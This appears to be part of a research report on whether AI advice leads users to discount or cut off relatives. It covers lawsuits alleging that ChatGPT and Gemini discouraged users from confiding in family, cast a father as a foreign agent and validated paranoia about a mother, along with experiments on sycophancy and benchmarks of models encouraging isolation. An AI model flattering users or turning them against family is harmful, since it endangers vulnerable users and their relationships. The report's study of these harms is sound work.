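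Sharma and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues of the most popular posts in the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Several posters had started using an AI for practical purposes and ended up with a companion without meaning to. A person may likewise come to rely on an AI to interpret other people after first asking for help wording one text to her sister.

The users in the Chinese community that Pang and colleagues studied had found one another, although an AI doesn't supply fellow believers as a high-demand group does. They swapped instructions for shaping an AI's personality, celebrated relationship milestones, and worked together to make sense of updates that changed how a partner behaved. A user whose mother thinks the relationship is unhealthy could find plenty of people there who disagree with her mother. Members also shared accounts of distress and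 loss, so a newcomer would hear about bad experiences too.

Users describe their own lives in interviews and forum posts, as converts do in testimonies. When a user says her AI partner has made her more patient with her husband, only her husband could confirm it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Lawsuits include more about what happened after the conversations, because relatives and lawyers have reconstructed it, but they present one side's case. No court has yet found that the AI caused a death in any of the three cases below.

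Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI. In the *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers at Edelson PC allege that ChatGPT worked to displace his family, and they quote one of its replies about his brother. ChatGPT said that his brother might love him, but "he's only met the version of you you let him see". It added that it had seen it all and was still his friend.

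The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact obtained portions of the transcripts from the family, including the message that prompted this reply. Adam had written that ChatGPT was his only friend, and "Maybe my brother too", except that his brother was friends with "what I show him". So Adam raised the idea that his brother didn't really know him. ChatGPT agreed and compared itself favourably with his brother. The reply was 384 words long, and the complaint quotes about a tenth of it.

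This reply treats Adam's brother as loving but uninformed, without the insults found in the Claude study's labels. That could lead Adam to discount almost anything his brother said about him, including anything kind. Adam could have told his brother more, but his parents' lawyers allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family. After he described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, it told him it was "okay—and honestly wise" not to open up to her about such pain for now. According to Edelson PC, it also urged him to hide a sign of how much danger he was in, and offered to help him work out who might be safest to talk to.

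Adam still lived with his parents and siblings, and the talk with his mother took place about two weeks before he died. If the allegations are right, his family saw him every day but didn't know what they needed to respond to. The same was true of the mother of Lofland and Stark's German convert. Parents can't object to something they don't know about, so there is no objection to discredit.

OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that the complaint quotes Adam's chats selectively, that he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT, and that he broke its terms of use. According to PolitiFact, it also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also said Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly asked people close to him for help and they had ignored him.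 If so, he may have doubted his family before ChatGPT said anything about them.

Both sides could be quoting accurately. One remark about Adam's mother, made just after she had disappointed him, might have affected him more or less than a hundred reminders to talk to someone he trusted. The full transcripts are under seal, so the public can't check how the advice was balanced. There is also no proof that Adam would have told his mother more if ChatGPT had encouraged him to.

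### Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old in Florida, helped run his father's debt-relief business. In August 2025 he was using Google's AI, Gemini, for shopping, writing and travel plans. He was estranged from his wife and began confiding in Gemini. The conversations turned into a romance and then into a story about federal agents and secret missions. He died by suicide that October, and in March 2026 his father, Joel, sued Google.

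The allegations about Jonathan's father, Joel, go further than anything in the reply about Adam's brother. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) reports that Gemini suggested Joel "couldn't be trusted". ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* quotes the allegation that it called him a "foreign intelligence asset". *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges Gemini told Jonathan to cut off contact with him. If this is accurate, Gemini both discredited Joel and advised Jonathan to cut contact.

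Joel and Jonathan stayed in contact for a while. Joel told Jargon that they were close, often made pizza together on Sundays, and had recently gone to a trade show and talked about opening another office. In late September, Jonathan suddenly quit the company and, Joel said, "went dark on me."

The timing fits the allegation but doesn't prove it. Jonathan was also going through a divorce and facing a domestic violence charge, to which he had pleaded not guilty. An agreement he made with prosecutors that September required him to stop contacting his wife, so the court case had already cut him off from one of the people closest to him. He told his father that he was leaving to do something different. Nothing reported from the transcripts shows whether he believed what Gemini allegedly said about his father, or whether that was why he stopped talking to his father.

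Google responds that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play, that Gemini made clear it was an AI, and that it referred Jonathan to a crisis line many times. If both sides treated the story as fiction, calling his father a foreign agent was only part of the plot. But the complaint alleges that when Jonathan asked in August whether they were role-playing, Gemini said no and called his question a "classic dissociation response". Jargon, whose newspaper reviewed the transcripts, reports that Gemini reminded him several times that it was a language model playing a role, after which the story resumed.

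The alleged answer to Jonathan's question resembles the way Claude treated mixed feelings about a husband or wife. It explains the user's doubt as a symptom, so he has less reason to act on it. Jonathan's father, Joel, might have heard the same explanation if he had asked the same question, but he never had the chance. Jonathan had mentioned that he was talking to Gemini about being a better person, and once said it had convinced him that AI can be real. Joel thought that was odd but wasn't alarmed. He found the chats, about 2,000 printed pages, only after his son's death.

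Chow quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, who thinks Google's decision that August to make Gemini's memory automatic and persistent may have been one factor. But a long conversation can keep a story going without lasting memory, and nobody has shown which mattered here.

### The Soelberg case

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Their estates have filed separate suits against OpenAI. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports allegations that ChatGPT told Soelberg that his friends were trying to kill him, and that his mother was spying on him and had also tried to kill him.

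The mother and son lived in the same house, according to Sud.ua's *У США суд розгляне справу проти OpenAI*. They had at least as much contact as any family in these cases, but it didn't protect either of them. If a man believes his mother is trying to kill him, seeing her every day may only frighten him more. How much continued contact can help depends on whether he thinks she is mistaken or dangerous.

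It is not clear whether Soelberg or ChatGPT first suggested that his mother was spying on him. Legal Newsline says that ChatGPT "validated" this belief, which implies that he already held it, but also says that ChatGPT told him she was spying. The complaint brought for his estate describes a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe", and says that he had struggled with alcohol. Even a complete transcript might not show whether he would have come to fear his mother without ChatGPT.

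In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the suit brought for Soelberg's estate. OpenAI had argued that the two suits were an improper attempt to recover twice for the same events by using parallel courts. The judge decided that the suits were different enough for both to continue. The ruling was procedural and didn't decide whether ChatGPT said what the estates allege or whether it caused the deaths.

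### Rates without outcomes and outcomes without rates

Suppose an AI tells a million people that a relative can't be trusted. Most ignore it, 1,000 gradually stop listening to that relative, and three die in circumstances that lead to lawsuits. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. The company's logs would contain the million replies but little about what happened afterward. The lawsuits would cover the three deaths but would not show how many other people had read similar replies. Neither record would identify the 1,000 people who stopped listening to their relative.

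In the logs, Sharma and colleagues found Claude confirming stories of persecution that involved users' relatives. This makes the lawsuits somewhat more believable, because other companies' models could plausibly have done the same. But it's impossible to tell from the logs whether such replies caused anyone's death, or from the lawsuits whether the relationship conversations rated moderate or severe usually ended badly.

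The three cases are also not fully independent, because the same law firm, Edelson PC, represents Adam Raine's parents, Joel Gavalas and the estate of Suzanne Adams. Lawyers who have described one AI as turning a user against his family may look for the same pattern in the next client's transcripts, and people with similar stories may seek out the firm. The pattern could still be real, because the firm didn't write the chats. The companies also have reasons to emphasise the messages in which their AI told users to seek help.

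People sue over extreme harm. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists cases against OpenAI over suicides, a mass shooting and an alleged plan to poison a husband. A man is unlikely to sue because his sister still phones every week but no longer takes his advice seriously. That outcome is the closest to pre-emptive reframing, and the most likely to be missing from both kinds of record.

Experiments can test whether flattering advice changes how people treat each other, but they seldom follow a relationship for months. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users and following them across many conversations. This seems feasible, since more than half of the AI companion users in an earlier survey agreed to donate their chats. To learn what happened to the relationship, researchers would also need to interview the other person in it, such as a sister or husband, and users who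 have come to distrust a relative may be the least willing to help researchers contact that person.

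## Experiments and model tests on AI advice about other people

Records of real use can show what an AI told a woman about her sister, but not what she would have thought of her sister without that advice. Researchers can test this by randomly giving people different advice about similar quarrels. The best-known experiments of this kind appear in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often AI models take the user's side, then tested how this affects the user.

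### How often models take the user's side

The researchers gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompts included 3,027 general requests for advice and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature. The other 2,000 were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. An AI judge counted how many replies explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no clear position.

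On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The Reddit posts are the most relevant here because they all involve another person. Cheng and colleagues used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

A model can side with a user without criticising the other person. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model replied that the behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The reply attributes no bad motive to the girlfriend, but when she finds out and objects, the user will already have a flattering explanation to answer her with.

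### Three experiments on conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, people imagined being the person most readers had blamed in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done, and wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma. In the third, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with an AI that either took their side or didn't.

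Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table compares people who received the sycophantic advice with the others.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
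| Imagined dilemma, with advice labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment. People may be harder to sway about a quarrel they lived through than about one they have just read about. Eight turns of conversation still shifted their ratings of how right they had been by one point.

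The advice also affected what people wrote to the other person. Of those given critical advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice.

All these figures compare an AI that approved with one that disapproved. If people started at 4 on the scale, a one-point gap could mean that flattery raised them to 5, that criticism lowered them to 3, or some of both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because readers often took the neutral replies they tried as quiet approval. The experiments therefore show that an AI's verdict on a quarrel can change people's minds, but not how much flattery alone changes them.

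Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic advice 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third, they also trusted its source more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Thumbs-up ratings in Claude's logs also suggest that people prefer sycophantic advice.

### Tone, labels and warnings

Making the reply sound neutral and machine-like rather than warm and human made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Flattery can also sound impartial. According to Stanford University, the models rarely told users that they were "right" and tended to use neutral, academic language. Participants often called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment the advice had more effect on those who thought the adviser was objective.

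Telling people that the advice came from an AI didn't reduce its influence either, although they trusted it less than identical advice that supposedly came from a person.

A more explicit warning had similar results. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic AI. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw the same banner plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. Both banners slightly lowered trust in the AI (d between −0.11 and −0.18), but neither reliably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

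The experiment can't rule out small benefits. The researchers had set d = 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that would matter, but the results are compatible with the stronger banner making people less sure of themselves by as much as 0.20. Still, Spearing and colleagues found a similar gap between trust and influence when they discredited AI as a source of economic arguments.

A warning about Nina's brother might work better than these banners did. Nina wants to hear that her plan is good, and people may find it easier to ignore a warning about a flatterer than one about a critic.

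### What the models should be compared with

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded to the experiments in a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, which *Science* published in July 2026. Meng accepted that the experiments established a causal link, but questioned the human answers Cheng and colleagues used for comparison. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's objection that highly rated online comments may not reflect real social life, where people flatter one another too. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic and be less attractive to use.

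In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues replied that strangers with no stake in the conflict are a reasonable comparison because many people treat AI as a neutral outside opinion. They had found similar results when they used paid online workers as the comparison group. They agreed that people close to the user might respond differently, but left open whether those people would be more or less like the AI.

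That open question matters for outside ties. Nina loses little by asking an AI instead of her friends if they would all have told her what she wanted to hear, but she may lose a lot if her brother is the one person who would have disagreed.

Meng's objection concerns how sycophantic the models are and doesn't affect the comparison between randomly assigned groups. No independent team appears to have published a replication of those results. The warning experiment used the same kind of chat, but it involved several of the same researchers, and it couldn't retest the original effect because everyone got the sycophantic AI.

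### Making up with someone and listening to them

None of these experiments measured how much weight people gave to what the other person said next. Nina might apologise to her brother for going quiet and still ignore his worry about the lease, or she might refuse to apologise because she thinks he was rude, but read the lease anyway.

Researchers could directly measure how much weight people give to advice from friends and relatives. Suppose Nina thinks the studio has a 70% chance of surviving its first year. Her brother tells her his estimate is 30%, and she lowers hers to 60%, a quarter of the way to his. If people moved a quarter of the way on average after talking to a neutral AI, but only a tenth after talking to a sycophantic one, the sycophantic AI would have reduced the influence of their friends and relatives. No published experiment appears to have done this with advice from someone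 the participant knows.

Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may help explain how the advice works. This looks more like an epistemic bubble than an echo chamber. If so, the effect might be easy to reverse, because the other person can supply the missing point of view.

In a study of 1,099 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who discuss a conflict with a sycophantic AI come away with a worse opinion of the other person. After one conversation, those who had talked to a sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to a neutral AI, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

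This is the most direct evidence so far against the idea that ordinary flattery discredits outsiders, but it covers only a single conversation, in which the AI's task was to affirm the user. An AI that called the other person manipulative or toxic, as Claude sometimes did in real conversations, might have a different effect.

One experiment measured how much a message counts as evidence, though for another purpose. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) had people read an apology or an accusation in an imagined scenario, with or without a label saying that AI had helped to write it. They estimated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to send such a message, which are the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. The label made messages less informative about the sender's character. An AI interpreter could therefore weaken a brother's heartfelt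 text as evidence of his warmth by remarking that it reads as though a chatbot wrote it. But the participants were judging an imaginary sender, whereas Nina has thirty years of other evidence about her brother's warmth.

### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues also ran the longest relevant experiment. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

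Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one had these effects:

- People became almost as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19).
- They were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7 instead of 5.70 (d = 0.20).
- They spent about as much time with other people as before (d = −0.03, not significant).

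People's experience of their relationships changed modestly, while the time they gave them stayed the same. This is close to the pattern this report concerns, and a relative counting visits would not have noticed the change. But people can be less satisfied with a relationship and still be influenced by it. A woman may find talking with her brother less pleasant than talking with an AI and still take his advice, perhaps because the conversation was unpleasant enough to make her think.

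The trial also suggests why satisfaction fell. People who used the neutral AI felt noticeably better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. Among those who used the sycophantic AI, that difference almost disappeared, and this change statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. The sycophantic AI group didn't report feeling less understood by other people than the neutral group did, so the AI seems to have raised their standard for feeling understood without criticizing anyone.

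In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants expect that it would take more effort to be understood by someone they would normally confide in (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26). If Nina feels that way, she may not mention the studio to her brother at all, so he would have no chance to raise an objection for the AI to explain away.

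The AI in the three-week trial kept no memory between sessions, so these effects don't depend on the AI building up a view of someone's family. They also weren't concentrated among people with weak social ties. But the effects are small, and three weeks is short compared with the years a member may spend in a high-demand group, so nobody knows whether the effects would grow or fade over a longer period.

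Studies of AI companions don't settle this either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on the companions' social effects as mixed.

### When AI helps people reconsider

AI can also make people more open to views they had rejected. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) describes experiments with 2,190 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to that evidence, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated topic with the AI. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

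These believers responded to facts when the model addressed their particular reasons, although Nguyen had doubted that facts alone would help people in echo chambers. *Just the facts*, a follow-up by the same team, found that the effect depended on the model being able to present evidence. Another follow-up found that the dialogues worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

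*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, published by Costello and other colleagues in January 2026, reports experiments in which GPT-4o was told to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and participants rated it more favourably when it argued for the theory. Instructing it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories.

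These results suggest that a member of a high-demand group could use an AI to check her teacher's claims. The AI might do this better than her sister, who may know little about the doctrine or lose her temper. But the experiments didn't include members of such groups, and conspiracy believers, unlike group members, seldom have many close friends who share their belief.

They also concern public facts. An AI can draw on extensive investigations of the 11 September attacks, but it has no such record of whether Nina's brother is envious. An instruction to be accurate may therefore restrain its claims about explosives more than its guesses about a brother's motives, because nothing on record contradicts those guesses.

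Evidence that AI advice helps people understand someone close to them comes mainly from interviews. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), half of the people interviewed thought AI really helped them manage their relationships. Some valued it for offering another perspective. One woman doubted that it had changed her relationship much, but said it improved conversations and made her "less harsh". Those who found the AI helpful tended to use it less over time, partly because they had learned to communicate well without it. Cheng and colleagues had feared the opposite, that people would become dependent on AI, though their participants only predicted whether they would use it again.

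### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies have written rules about some of these risks. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, and encouraging real connection as a form of care. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has included a section on respecting real-world ties since October 2025. That section tells models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the AI. Both documents also tell models not to be sycophantic.

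The rules on isolation are better suited to preventing an AI from cutting people off from their critics than to preventing it from discrediting those critics in advance. Suppose an AI tells Nina to go to Sunday lunch, be kind to her brother and remember that his worries are really about the café he lost. It has encouraged her to see her family and hasn't offered itself as a substitute, but it has also given her a reason to dismiss what her brother says. If its explanation of him is wrong, the rules against sycophancy and dishonesty might apply, but only if somebody could tell that it was wrong or that the AI had offered it to please her.

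### Tests of whether models support outside ties

Three recent sets of tests examine how models respond when users rely on them instead of on other people. All three use an AI judge to score the replies.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) had one AI play a user who grows steadily more attached to or dependent on another AI. The four characters it played include a recently widowed retiree and a lawyer who begins by asking about a difficult friendship. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT, some of them rewritten, to test 26 models, including several released in September 2026. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) covered 809 behaviours in ten models, with an AI playing teenage and adult users.

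| Test | Length of conversation | Behaviour most relevant to outside ties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMPASS | Up to 12 turns | Reinforcing dependence, including acting as a substitute for people (0 to 3, lower is better) | From 0.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.99 (an older Grok model) |
| EUDAIMONIA | First reply | Offering itself as a replacement for human relationships | Models did this in 63% of checks |
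| EUDAIMONIA | Two to five turns | All its requirements together | Lowest violation rates: Grok-4.7 (20.1%) and GPT-6 Astra (24.0%) |
| ImpactBench | Up to six turns | Encouraging isolation | Models avoided this in 23.3% of checks |

These percentages don't show how models usually behave. Huang and colleagues kept only checks that at least one of three older models had failed, and the simulated users in ImpactBench had instructions to keep pushing when a model resisted. ImpactBench also runs only 60 conversations for each behaviour, six per model. Across all its social measures, models avoided the harmful behaviour 55.7% of the time, so they seem especially prone to encouraging isolation under pressure.

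The CoMPASS scores depend on the judge. The two judges ranked the eight models almost identically overall, but reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons between pressured and ordinary conversations. They agreed only weakly about whether a reply accepted the role of a substitute for people. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In EUDAIMONIA, for example, Grok went from the highest overall violation rate to the lowest in 19 months.

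One reply in CoMPASS comes close to discounting. When a simulated user talked of bringing decisions to the AI first, a Grok model agreed and added, "Saves time vs. chasing opinions." The reply treated other people's advice as a waste of time, though it didn't tell the user to avoid anyone. The judges gave it the worst possible score, but for encouraging dependence on the AI. CoMPASS has no separate measure for dismissing other people's opinions, and the same model could have dismissed the user's sister's opinion while praising the user's independence.

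EUDAIMONIA comes closest to detecting an AI advisor that discounts other people without ever recommending that the user break contact. One of its requirements forbids deference, which includes going along with a user's questionable beliefs, and a belief about a brother's motives could qualify. The judge is also instructed to count consistently siding with the user in conflicts as deference. But the judge sees only the user's account, so it can't tell whether a criticism of the brother is fair. The judge also agreed least with human raters on deference and flattery, at 70%.

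Definitions of harm can also miss the problem. Nguyen and colleagues' taxonomy of companion risks defines isolation as distancing that results in "reduced or absent contact with others". Someone who rings her brother every week but no longer takes him seriously wouldn't meet that definition. Another category, for difficulties in social relationships, might cover her if she or her brother noticed anything wrong.

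No published test appears to measure this kind of discounting directly, and some could reward it. An AI that urged Nina to stay close to her brother but gently explained away everything he said would score well on any measure of encouraging human contact. A test could catch this by giving a model two versions of the brother, one who objects to the studio and one who approves, with the same history and the same knowledge of the lease. If the model looked for hidden motives only in the brother who objected, it would be discounting him for disagreeing.
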